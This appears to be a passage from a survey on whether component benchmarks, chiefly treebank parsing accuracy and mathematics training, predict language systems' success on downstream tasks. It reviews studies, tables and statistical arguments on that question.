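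The choice of program could matter more than the choice of parser. The organisers' own program scored 68.1% with the Berkeley parser, while a competing team's main entry, based on the same parser, scored 54.2%. That 14-point gap is wider than the 8-point gap between the best and worst of the six parsers in the table.

Xu, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *TAG Parser Evaluation using Textual Entailments*, ran into the same problem with newer parsers. Their systems used tree-adjoining grammar, in which each word comes with a small piece of tree and the parser joins the pieces. Three versions had attachment scores of 86.7, 90.2 and 90.3 on these trees. With the group's own rules for deciding entailment, they answered 63.8%, 66.1% and 68.4% of the questions correctly, in the same order as their parsing scores. Xu and colleagues then gave the two better versions the Cambridge rules. Both improved,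 but the version with the attachment score of 90.2 now did better, answering 75.7% correctly compared with 72.4% for the version with 90.3.

Yuret, Rimell and Han (2012) later introduced a standard entailment program to reduce this variation. It could be used with any parser that produces a common type of dependency link.

### Why a good proxy can fail among the best systems

The six PETE parsers also had close attachment scores, all between 89.8 and 93.2. Because of what statisticians call *restriction of range*, a proxy can correlate well with its target across systems that vary widely and still be almost useless for ranking the best few.

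The arithmetic is short. Suppose that across a wide group of systems the proxy and the target have a correlation of r. If both are scaled to have a variance of 1, a straight line through the data accounts for r² of the variance in the target. The remaining 1 − r² is scatter around the line, due to everything else that affects the target. Now keep only a narrower group, whose proxy scores have a standard deviation u times as large as before. The scatter stays the same, but the variance that the line accounts for shrinks to r²u². The new correlation is the square root of the line's share of the total:

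r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.8 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.2/√0.40, or about 0.32. The proxy accounts for 64% of the variance in the target in the wide group and 10% in the narrow one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen systems is also better at the target about 80% of the time in the wide group and about 60% of the time in the narrow one. The correlation falls, even though the test is unchanged, because the systems have become more alike on the skill it measures while still differing in other ways.

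The formula assumes that an extra point on the proxy helps as much at the top of the range as at the bottom. If the benefit levels off once the parses are good enough, the correlation among the best systems is lower still. But a narrow range can only weaken a positive correlation, not make it negative, so if better parsing does help with the PETE questions, chance or the choice of items must also have contributed to the −0.6.

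### Swapping parsers inside one application

PETE was still a test made for parsers. In *Task-oriented Evaluation of Syntactic Parsers and Their Representations*, Miyao, Sætre and colleagues (2008) had already tried parsers in an application that biologists wanted, a program that searches biomedical abstracts for proteins that interact. A classifier decides whether a sentence reports an interaction between two proteins named in it. In "IL-8 recognizes and activates CXCR1", a parser can identify IL-8 as the subject of "recognizes" and CXCR1 as its object, and that path between the two names is a strong clue that the sentence reports an interaction.

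The classifier learned from the words around the two names and from the path between them. Miyao and colleagues changed only the parser. They tested on 225 abstracts and measured the program's F1 in finding interacting pairs. The table gives these scores for seven parsers with their output converted to dependency links, first trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and then retrained with biomedical abstracts.

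| Parser | Newspaper training | Biomedical retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (words only) | 51.1 | |
| Charniak and Johnson (2005) | 56.1 | 56.6 |
| Charniak (2000) | 55.2 | 56.8 |
| KSDEP | 55.2 | 58.3 |
| Enju | 55.0 | 56.7 |
| Stanford | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MST | 54.6 | 55.9 |
| Berkeley | 54.5 | 56.0 |

Every parser improved the program's score, by at least 3.4 points over using words alone. But the best and worst of the parsers trained on newspaper text differed by only 1.6 points, and Miyao and colleagues concluded that all of them performed at almost the same level.

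The treebank score was at best a weak guide to these small differences. Charniak and Johnson's parser came first in both rankings. It beat the Stanford parser by about five points of bracket F1 in Kummerfeld and colleagues' later comparison on section 23, but by 1.2 points in finding proteins. The Berkeley parser also scored well above the Stanford parser on section 23, yet it was slightly less useful for finding proteins.

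Other choices affected the score more than the choice of parser did. When Miyao and colleagues gave the classifier Charniak and Johnson's output as Penn-style trees instead of dependency links, the score fell from 56.1 to 52.1. Retraining KSDEP on biomedical text added 3.1 points. KSDEP was also about twenty times as fast as Charniak and Johnson's parser. A team with millions of abstracts to process might well care more about that speed than about 0.9 points of accuracy. Miyao and colleagues warned that another task could give different results.

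A companion experiment covered a much wider range of parsing accuracy. *Evaluating the Effects of Treebank Size in a Practical Application for Parsing* (Sagae, Miyao and colleagues, 2008) used the same abstracts and a similar program, but only one parser design. Increasing the parser's training data from 100 to 8,000 biomedical sentences raised its labelled accuracy from about 72.5% to 85.6%. This time, parsing accuracy and success in finding proteins were strongly correlated.

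In this experiment, one extra point of parsing accuracy raised the extraction score by only roughly 0.25 points, so the whole 13-point range added a little over 3 points. Sagae and colleagues gained about half as much by changing only the part-of-speech tagger. When they kept the newspaper-trained parser but replaced the newspaper-trained tagger with one trained on biomedical text, the score rose from 55.2 to 56.9. They also found that a relatively small increase in the number of labelled protein pairs might help more than a much larger treebank.

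### When the parsing score was informative

These studies suggest that a higher parsing score predicted better application results when the application relied on the parse, the parsers shared a design, parsing errors were what limited the application's performance, and the scores were far apart. No single study varied all four conditions, so it is hard to say how much each one matters.

Applications differ in how heavily they rely on the parse. *The 2018 Shared Task on Extrinsic Parser Evaluation* (Fares, Oepen and colleagues, 2018) tested parsers from a competition in three applications, each retrained for every parser's output. Across the nine parsers with fully comparable results, the rank correlation between labelled attachment score and success in the application was 0.75 for working out who holds an opinion, about 0.6 for extracting biological events, and 0.05 for working out which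 words a "not" applies to. The opinion program made central use of paths through the tree. The negation program used the tree along with the words, their dictionary forms and their part-of-speech tags, and its results followed the accuracy of the detailed tags much more closely (0.75). With nine parsers, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be chance, but the contrast between opinions and negation is large.

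An application can also work without a parse. Miyao and colleagues list a 2006 system that found interacting proteins from word sequences alone and scored 59.0. Their own best result, from combining two parsers, was 59.5. The groups prepared their data differently, so the two scores can't be compared directly, but a developer could not have learned anything from a parsing score about how well the 2006 system would work.

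A shared design matters because similar parsers tend to have similar weaknesses, so when one improves on the average sentence, it has probably improved on the hard ones as well. The tree-adjoining parsers fit this pattern. In *End-to-end Graph-based TAG Parsing with Neural Networks*, Kasai, Frank and colleagues (2018) raised the attachment score for this kind of grammar to 93.3. Their parser answered 78.1% of the PETE questions correctly, ahead of both the 2010 winner and Xu and colleagues' best system. It also recovered 64.9% of the dependencies in Rimell and colleagues' test, compared with 59.4% for an earlier tree-adjoining parser with an attachment score of 91.0. The six parsers in the PETE table, by contrast, came from several traditions, so an extra point for one could come from constructions that another already handled well.

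Even when an application uses the parse, better parsing helps only if parsing errors are causing its mistakes. Parsing errors caused 17 of the 22 mistakes in the Cambridge PETE system, but they did not explain the mistakes of a program that judged whether reviews were favourable. *How Important is Syntactic Parsing Accuracy?* (Gómez-Rodríguez, Alonso-Alonso and Vilares, 2017) tested four parsers in this program, which scores positive and negative words and uses the parse to adjust for words such as "not" and "very". The parsers' labelled attachment scores ran from 88.4 to 91.8. On one set of 2,000 film reviews, the program was right 68.1% of the time without these grammatical rules and between 72.0% and 73.0% with them, depending on the parser. The parser with the highest attachment score gave the lowest of the four results. Across three sets of reviews, no two parsers' results differed significantly.

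Gómez-Rodríguez and colleagues suggest several reasons. The links that matter most for this task are easy to find, and even the weakest parser found more than 92% of the negations. A sentence may express its opinion in several places, so the program can still judge it correctly when part of the parse is wrong. Some parsing errors make no difference, because the program treats adverbs and adjectives identically when they strengthen another word.

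They also trained one of the parsers on smaller and smaller parts of the treebank, to see how bad parsing had to be before the program's judgements got worse. The parser's labelled attachment score was 51.4 with 0.1% of the training sentences and 75.6 with 1%, and the program's judgements improved along with the parses up to about 5%. The judgements stopped improving when the parser's score was somewhere between 82.6 and 85.0, although the parser reached 88.8 with the full treebank. The attachment score was therefore informative to a developer of this program only up to about 85.

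Small differences between parsers' scores were uninformative even where better parsing still helped. In the 2018 shared task, the top five parsers' average results across the three applications were within 0.4 points of one another. At the rate Sagae and colleagues measured, a parser would need to be four points more accurate to improve protein extraction by one point. The five highest-scoring parsers of 2019 and 2020 differed by 0.07 points of bracket F1. Bracket F1 and dependency accuracy are different scales, but if a point on each were worth about the same, that difference would change the extraction score by less than 0.02 points.

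## Whether training the component skill improves the whole

Parsing scores and success in an application sometimes rose together, but that does not show that better parsing caused the success. For example, BERT and RoBERTa are language models of similar size, but RoBERTa was trained for longer and on more text. When researchers turn both models into parsers, RoBERTa links 93.0% of English words to the right governor and BERT links 91.9%. RoBERTa is also better at judging whether one sentence follows from another, with 88.4% correct compared with 84.1%. Learning more grammar might have made RoBERTa better at inference, or the extra training might have improved both skills separately.

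Researchers can separate these explanations by training one copy of a model on the component skill, keeping everything else the same, and comparing it on the target task with a copy that skipped the training. If the skill contributes, the trained copy should do better. Sagae and colleagues did something close to this when they trained one parser on more and more sentences and found that protein extraction improved. But they had designed their extraction program to read parse trees. A modern language model goes from text to answer without a separate parsing stage, so training it to parse might improve only its parsing.

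### Adding a parsing stage

Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, ran this experiment on BERT and RoBERTa, which had learned from ordinary text by predicting missing words. They added a layer that scores every pair of words for how likely one is to govern the other, then trained the layer and the model together on an English treebank. They kept the layer simple so that the model would have to learn most of the grammar. They then replaced the parsing layer with one for a particular task and *fine-tuned* the model, training it further on examples of that task. They fine-tuned the comparison model in the same way, but without first training it to parse.

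The models did learn to parse. RoBERTa reached an unlabelled attachment score of 93.0 and a labelled score of 90.5, about as good as the best parsers of the time. Because treebank training might have overwritten useful knowledge, Glavaš and Vulić also tried freezing the original model during this training and storing what was learned in small added components called adapters.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four English tests. The hard inference test contains sentence pairs that fool a model that relies mostly on shared words.

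| Model | Parsing stage | Inference | Paraphrase | Social common sense | Hard inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 84.1 | 92.4 | 60.7 | 53.3 |
| BERT | Whole model | 84.4 | 91.9 | 58.8 | 56.7 |
| BERT | Adapters | 84.1 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa | None | 88.4 | 94.7 | 67.2 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa | Whole model | 87.7 | 94.9 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa | Adapters | 87.9 | 94.7 | 67.3 | 66.3 |

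When the whole model learned to parse, three of the eight scores rose and five fell. The largest gain, 3.4 points, was for BERT on hard inference, where one would expect grammar to help most. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa did not show the same gain because it had already learned the relevant grammar from training on more text. That doesn't explain why RoBERTa lost 2.9 points on the same test, so chance may account for part of both changes.

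Glavaš and Vulić found more encouraging results in other languages. For example, they trained a multilingual model on a Turkish treebank, then fine-tuned it on a task in English and tested it on the same task in Turkish. The multilingual version of BERT gained up to 5.4 points this way. But the treebank training had also exposed the model to more Turkish text. To check whether the extra text alone could explain the gains, they trained the model to predict missing words in the same sentences, without using the trees.

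| Task and language | No extra stage | Parsing | Missing words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, French | 86.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |
| Paraphrase, Chinese | 76.4 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Common sense, Turkish | 52.0 | 57.4 | 56.4 |
| Common sense, Chinese | 61.2 | 65.4 | 63.2 |

Training to predict missing words reproduced between about half and nearly all of each gain. This control covered only cases where parsing had seemed to help. That selection favours parsing, because cases where chance had raised the parsing result were more likely to be included.

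Glavaš and Vulić also compared the models' internal representations of sentences before and after training. Learning to parse changed BERT's upper layers about as much as learning the inference task did, but in a different way. So BERT probably did learn something new from the treebank, but not what the inference task required.

This experiment measures how additional training on parsing affects a model already trained on a great deal of text. It can't show whether the model relies on the grammar it has already learned. Similarly, spelling lessons would do little for a novelist who spells well, even though novelists need to spell. Glavaš and Vulić expected grammatical annotation to remain useful for languages with too little text to train a large model.

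Their result also applies to only one way of teaching grammar. *GiLT* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that works out links between words as it writes and uses them to adjust how much weight it gives to each earlier word. When the links came from ordinary dependency trees, the model scored 72.3 on a set of grammar tests, about the same as a plain model's 72.1. When the links reflected meaning, such as who performs an action, it scored 79.7. A larger plain model scored only 71.8, so the additional parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) do not explain the gain. Adding the mechanism to GPT-2, an older language model, and fine-tuning it also made it better at classifying texts.

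### Trees compared with meaningless tokens

Instead of adding grammar at the end, researchers can include it from the start. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*, had a parser analyze about 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then wrote its trees into the text. A *token* is a word or part of a word, and a language model reads and predicts text one token at a time. Each opening or closing bracket of a tree became a token too. Wang and colleagues trained five models of one billion parameters from scratch, giving each a different version of the same text:

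```
Plain text:      Cats chase mice
Tree:            (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)
Doubled tree:    (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S)
One pause:       Cats · chase · mice ·
Two pauses:      Cats · · chase · · mice · ·
```

The dots stand for a pause token that carries no information about the sentence. Trees make the text two to three times as long, and a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so trees give it more computation before it predicts the next word. If a model trained with trees beats one trained on plain text, either the grammar or the extra computation could be responsible. The versions with pause tokens were needed to separate these explanations, because they add similar computation without any grammar.

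Wang and colleagues tested the models on 11 sets of multiple-choice questions about science, common sense and general knowledge, and on two grammar tests. In BLiMP, a model passes an item if it gives a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair of similar ones. The other test, SG, checks whether the model gives a low probability to words that break the grammar of a sentence.

| Training text | Length, relative to plain text | Average on 11 tasks | BLiMP | SG |
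|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1 | 53.20 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Tree | about 2.4 | 53.56 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Doubled tree | about 3.2 | 55.88 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause | 2 | 55.17 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 3 | 55.80 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

Wang and colleagues' doubled-tree model gained 2.68 points over plain text, but adding two pauses per word instead gave a gain of 2.60. The gain over plain text is therefore not evidence that grammar helped. Without the pause comparison, Wang and colleagues might have credited grammar. The similar gains don't prove that the trees helped only by adding computation, since two models can reach the same average in different ways.

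Wang and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for the averages by repeatedly redrawing the list of 11 tasks at random, to see how much the result depended on which tasks they had chosen. The intervals are 48.4 to 63.1 for the doubled-tree model, 48.7 to 63.2 for two pauses and 46.4 to 60.3 for plain text. They are wide because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty. The doubled-tree model had the highest average in 52% of the redrawn lists and the two-pause model in 42%.

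Comparing two models on the same questions is more informative. The doubled-tree model scored 4.16 points higher than the two-pause model on yes-or-no reading questions (95% interval 2.02 to 6.30) and 0.94 points lower on choosing the most likely continuation of a passage (0.19 to 1.68). None of the other nine differences was statistically significant. The two-pause model had the higher average when the reading questions were excluded.

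Wang and colleagues also compared the models on a slightly different set of ten tasks, with most questions drawn from the main test. The doubled-tree model scored 2.92 points higher than the plain-text model (1.95 to 3.84) but only 0.26 points higher than the two-pause model (−0.68 to 1.20), so its real advantage over the two-pause model could still be about one point. They trained one model of each kind, so these intervals don't account for chance differences between training runs.

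The remaining imbalances in the design mostly favour the tree models. Their versions of the text are slightly longer than the paired pause versions, and they received a parser's analysis of every test question. Even so, the single-tree model, which scored best on both grammar tests, averaged 1.6 points less than the one-pause model on the 11 tasks. About half of that gap came from the passage-continuation task. A developer who picked a model by its grammar scores would have chosen one of the weaker models for the other tasks.

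Trees helped more in smaller models trained on less text. Wang and colleagues trained models of 500 million parameters on BBC news articles, and the single-tree model scored 82.8 on BLiMP, compared with 70.9 for the one-pause model. With one billion parameters and over a hundred times as much text, the single-tree model led by only one point. The two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the results are consistent with a model learning most of this grammar from plain text once it has been trained on enough of it.

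In the smallest models, of 100 million parameters, the brackets were also scattered at random among the words. The BLiMP score fell from 80.95 to 67.77, and the models wrote worse summaries than with correct trees, but they answered yes-or-no reading questions equally well (68.08% compared with 68.07%).

### From mathematics to other tasks

Developers now often treat mathematics as a component of general reasoning. Its problems are well defined, and a program can check the final answer. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks. They compared more than 20 models with their versions from before reasoning training. They tested both versions on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning (such as programming, science and planning), and on tasks that need little reasoning (such as following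 formatting instructions).

They measured transfer with an index. For each test, they divided the change in score by the original score, then averaged these relative gains within each group to get G. The index for another group of tasks is:

TI = 100 × G(other group) / G(mathematics)

The index is positive if the model improved on the other tasks as well as in mathematics, and negative if it got worse on them.

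The results depended on the training method. In *supervised fine-tuning*, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer is right. On the tasks that need little reasoning, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning in the detailed results had a negative index, while five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive one.

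These models also differed in their data and developers, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, by both methods on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The table gives average scores. The 51.0 is recalculated from the individual test scores because the published average of 60.0 does not match them.

| Tasks | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
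|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods nearly doubled the mathematics score, but on tasks that need little reasoning, the fine-tuned model lost more than half its score while the model trained with reinforcement learning improved. Huan and colleagues checked which words each model had become more likely to use. When they asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model's word choices had shifted at 158 points, often towards words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" from its mathematics solutions, compared with only 14 points for the other model.

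The index is fragile because a very low starting score can produce a very large relative gain. The base model scored 10.7% on a planning test called ACPBench and 65.4% after reinforcement learning, a relative gain of 511%. Calculated from the published scores, the index for other reasoning is about 84 after reinforcement learning and 86 after fine-tuning. Without ACPBench, it drops to about 15 and zero, respectively. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, later measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from how Huan and colleagues ran the test.

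### Why the replications disagree

Cheng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same mathematics data. Fine-tuning again caused broad losses, and the gains from reinforcement learning did not reliably transfer either. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-14B improved on 8 of 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on 6. Google's Gemma 3 improved on 4 and got worse on 10. On a test of software tool use, Qwen's score fell from 30.9% to 22.7%, while Gemma's rose from 43.3% to 52.6%.

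They also found that, on 240 questions, the base Qwen model used an average of 3.24 different approaches per question before reinforcement learning and 2.66 after it, which may explain the losses. Training makes a model favour approaches that work on the training problems. This helps on another task if the same approaches work there, and hurts if the task needs one that training has made less likely.

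*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argued that earlier researchers had stopped fine-tuning too soon. Its model also showed little transfer after one pass through about 20,000 worked solutions. When training continued for eight passes, scores on several tests first fell and then rose above where they had started. All three groups in the next table fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on mathematics solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B. Each cell shows the score before and after fine-tuning.

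| Test | Huan and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 1.5 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Science questions | 42.6 → 55.9 | 42.4 → 56.1 | 44.1 → 63.3 |
| Programming | 29.7 → 21.9 | 29.4 → 18.8 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 → 42.3 | 66.2 → 22.0 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Spotting false statements | 35.7 → 2.3 | 35.8 → 0.0 | 54.7 → 72.8 |

Longer training can't account for the whole difference. One of Ren and colleagues' models scored 75.2% on spotting false statements even though it had seen each solution only once. The scores of 2.3% and 0.0% in the other two studies are far below what a model would get by guessing whether a statement is true. Those models may have failed to answer in the form the test expected, in which case their scores are weak evidence of whether they can recognize a falsehood.

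The results also depended on the training solutions. When Ren and colleagues used a collection with poorer solutions, the programming score fell from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even the scores on both mathematics tests fell slightly. When they used detailed solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, programming rose to 43.8% and science from 44.1% to 53.0%. They suggest that general habits carry over, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. If so, training on mathematics can improve other skills through these habits rather than through mathematical knowledge. Weaker models gained little from the same data and mostly learned to write longer answers. The training also made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

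Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning usually use different amounts of data. In their setup, reinforcement learning used eight attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning used one correct solution. When they fine-tuned a model on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, including about 98,000 wrong ones, it did as well on general reasoning tests as the model trained with reinforcement learning. With the best mixture of data, it did better. But 90% of that mixture came from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so a developer would still have needed that step. The result suggests that fine-tuning transfers badly mainly because of the examples developers usually give it.

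These studies disagree on how much mathematics training improves other skills, and they give good reasons why one experiment could not settle the question. An experimenter who had tried only one pass of fine-tuning would have concluded that mathematics training harms a model's other abilities. The same caution applies to the null results for parsing.

### Training for the test

Two models can also get similar scores on a component test but differ greatly in what else they can do. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes models trained to solve artificial logic problems. The model fine-tuned on complete proofs got 97.3% of new problems of the same kind right, compared with 90.3% for the one trained with reinforcement learning. But only reinforcement learning improved performance on other reasoning tests, and only when the rewards depended on correct answers. Someone who chose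 the model with the higher logic score would have picked the one whose training did not improve its performance on other tests.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let S be the score on the component test and T the performance on the target:

S = K + H

T = K + E

K is the skill that the test and the target share. H is whatever helps only on the test, such as exposure to its format, its annotators' conventions or its leaked answers. E is everything else that affects the target. Suppose these three vary independently among models not trained for the test, and K accounts for 80% of the variance in S. A model that scores ten points higher on the test will then be eight points better at the target on average.

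Suppose a developer trains a model for the test and its score rises by ten points. If the whole rise comes from K, the target improves by ten points. If the whole rise comes from H, the target does not improve, and if the training also damages E, the target gets worse. The eight-point prediction no longer applies, because it came from models whose scores differed for other reasons.

This is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimize it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to AI benchmarks and warns that a model can score well on a benchmark but lack the ability the test was meant to measure.

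Treebank parsing was open to this problem from the start, because researchers trained and tested parsers on trees by the same annotators. *Targeting the Benchmark* (2020) compares this practice, which is common in language processing, to a school preparing its pupils specifically for the exam. A high score then shows only that a program can learn the task from a particular set of examples, not that it has the ability in general.

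*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which researchers deliberately trained very small models on the published test questions. One model trained on nine tests beat the leading large models on them. On questions about stories, it scored 97.75, while GPT-4o, the best of the large models, scored 80.40. On a tenth test that it had not seen, it scored 6.8%.

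Most training for a test is less blatant and can produce some real improvement. For *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), researchers chose training documents that resembled the questions in one of ten benchmarks. Each selection gave the best or equal best result on its target benchmark. Documents chosen for one set of school science questions also improved results on other knowledge tests. Those chosen for a test of identifying what pronouns refer to improved results on another language test but lowered scores on knowledge questions. When the researchers chose documents to suit all ten benchmarks together, the model ranked between first and fourth on every one. When they instead chose documents to suit a separate collection of benchmarks, scores on the original ten rose as that collection became more varied, but only after it included more than a few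 benchmarks.

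## Understanding language without a parser

The pipeline assumption was that a system must parse language before it can understand it. Language models have no parsing stage, yet they summarize reports, translate and follow instructions in ordinary prose, which no parser-based system did reliably. RoBERTa got 88.4% of inference questions right without any training on trees, compared with 72.4% for the parser-based program that won PETE. The two tests are different, but a system clearly doesn't need a separate parser to understand sentences well.

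It is harder to say whether a system can also do without grammar. When researchers ask a language model to draw a tree, it usually does worse than a small parser trained for the job. Either the model understands sentences without knowing much grammar, or it knows more grammar than the drawing task shows.

### Asking a language model for a tree

Zhang and colleagues gave four language models the standard Penn test sentences and five worked examples. GPT-4 scored a bracket F1 of 73.4, GPT-3.5 66.6, and the two versions of Llama 3 47.9 and 11.6. The 2018 neural parser had scored 95.8, and even SPATTER, from 1995, had scored more than ten points higher than GPT-4. In some of its trees, GPT-4 had changed the words of the sentence while copying it. When a program flagged these errors and prompted GPT-4 for a new answer, the score rose to 79.0.

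*Better Benchmarking LLMs for Zero-Shot Dependency Parsing* (Ezquerro, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares, 2025) compared 19 open models with baselines that ignore the words of the sentence. The models saw one short example of the format. The best baseline for English links every word to the next one, which is right for 34.4% of words. Only two models did better, and the best of them, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, got 39.7%. In Hindi, no model beat the best baseline. Because the models might have seen the treebanks during training, the paper also tested a few models on recent *New York Times* articles, scored against a trained parser's output. Llama 3.1 was again the only one clearly ahead of the baselines.

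Somewhat newer models do better. *POS-Signature Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Dependency Parsing* (Afridi, Ali and Passarotti, October 2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 2,077 sentences of English web text. Without examples, the models had labelled attachment scores (LAS) of 64.7 and 62.9. With three examples, chosen for parts of speech resembling those of the test sentence, the scores rose to 72.4 and 73.2. Stanza, a parser trained on the same treebank, scored 88.0.

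Afridi and colleagues set the reasoning effort of gpt-oss to "none", so these scores don't show how well it could do if it reasoned first. In another condition, they gave both models one worked example and let them reason in writing before answering. The score of gpt-oss rose from 64.7 without examples to 70.0, but Qwen's fell slightly, to 61.7. Both models are also well behind the best of 2026, which seem to have no published scores on an English treebank. Researchers have tested stronger models in Arabic and several African languages.

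### Missing grammar or missing conventions

A model could score badly because it does not know which words belong together. It could also know this but fail to follow the annotators' conventions, and conventions can make a very large difference. Universal Dependencies (UD), the scheme used for the English web text, usually treats the content word as the governor. A related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD), more often chooses the grammatical word:

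```
UD:    The → soup    soup → cold    is → cold      cold → (root)
SUD:   The → soup    soup → is      is → (root)    cold → is
```

*AfriSUD* (Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program can convert either scheme into the other by fixed rules, so the choice between them is no evidence of how well someone has understood the sentence. Yet a perfect SUD tree for "The soup is cold" would have an unlabelled attachment score of only 25% when marked against the UD answer.

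Fluent speakers of a language can disagree about how to parse its sentences. In a study by Buzaaba and colleagues, trained native speakers annotated sentences in nine African languages. Two annotators working independently on 384 Kinyarwanda sentences chose the same governor and label for 76.0% of words. For Runyankore, the figure was 94.7%. The lower agreement in Kinyarwanda is no reason to think its annotators understood their own language less well.

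The models' errors fit the convention explanation. On English web text, Stanza's unlabelled score is 2.7 points above its labelled score, but the difference for gpt-oss without examples is 10.4 points. gpt-oss often links a word to the right governor but gives the relation the wrong name. The three chosen examples raised its labelled score by 7.7 points and its unlabelled score by 5.3, which Afridi and colleagues think is partly because examples show the model how UD names things. In the African languages, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found the right governor in 65% of the cases that SUD labels as possessive, but it never gave the right label and often called them objects instead.

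Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 help with the Penn conventions. Their program checked whether each small piece of GPT-4's tree occurred in the training trees. If a piece didn't, the program showed the model similar pieces from the treebank and let it revise its answer. This and the correction of copying slips raised F1 from 73.4 to 83.5. Mistakes inside noun phrases fell from 1,736 to 774, which was two-thirds of the total reduction in mistakes. One would expect knowledge of the conventions to help most there, because flat noun phrases are a Penn convention.

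However, misplaced prepositional phrases fell only from 1,390 to 1,263, and misplaced clauses rose slightly. Some of these may be genuine misreadings, but the program was badly suited to finding them. For instance, the wrong tree for the telescope sentence is made entirely of pieces common in the treebank, so nothing in it would have led the program to flag it.

A more direct way to find out whether a model has misread a phrase is to ask about it. *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4 on 20 sentences with an ambiguous prepositional phrase. The model judged parses correctly half the time when it wasn't told where to look, and 95% of the time when the request identified the phrase in question. Twenty sentences are too few to establish how often GPT-4 attaches such phrases correctly in general, but they show how much its apparent skill can depend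 on the request.

### What a few examples can teach

The strongest evidence that models lack conventions rather than grammar comes from Arabic. *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank* (Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on sentences in five city dialects and Standard Arabic. For each sentence, the request was supplemented with the ten training trees whose sentences were most similar in spelling. *Arabic Morphosyntactic Tagging and Dependency Parsing with Large Language Models* (Adel, Alhafni and Habash, 2026) had used the same method on a more varied collection of Standard Arabic. The table compares both papers' labelled attachment scores with those for other languages.

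| Model | Text | Examples | LAS without examples | LAS with examples | Supervised parser | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Arabic, six varieties | 10 | 72.0 | 87.3 | 88.9 | Abo Mokh and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Arabic, six varieties | 10 | 67.0 | 85.1 | 88.9 | Abo Mokh and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Standard Arabic | 10 | 78.3 | 88.2 | 89.3 | Adel and colleagues |
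| GPT-5.2 | Standard Arabic | 10 | 72.8 | 85.0 | 89.3 | Adel and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nine African languages | 5 | 42.4 | 59.2 | 77.5 | Buzaaba and colleagues |
| GPT-5.2 | Nine African languages | 5 | 16.5 | 52.5 | 77.5 | Buzaaba and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | English web text | 3 | 64.7 | 72.4 | 88.0 | Afridi and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-72B | English web text | 3 | 62.9 | 73.2 | 88.0 | Afridi and colleagues |

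Ten examples closed about nine-tenths of the gap between Gemini 3.6 Flash and the supervised parser. On a separate set of test sentences, Gemini scored 85.7 with examples, compared with 87.5 for the parser. Ten short sentences are too few to teach Arabic grammar, so Gemini must already have had most of the information it needed to draw the trees.

But the examples may have given Gemini trees to copy as well as the conventions. The sentences are short travel phrases, about nine units long once researchers have split off attached words such as prepositions. If one of the ten examples is nearly the same as the test sentence, the model can copy much of its tree. Adel and colleagues varied the choice of examples for another model, Qwen3. Its labelled score was 28.9 with no examples, 62.2 with ten random ones and 74.0 with the ten most similar to the test sentence. So about three-quarters of the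 improvement did not depend on finding similar sentences. The rest could come from copying, or from seeing the conventions for the particular constructions in the test sentence.

The ten least similar examples raised Qwen3's score only to 34.2, which is surprising if any set of trees is enough to teach the conventions. The least similar sentences may be unusual and illustrate few common constructions, but Adel and colleagues did not test this.

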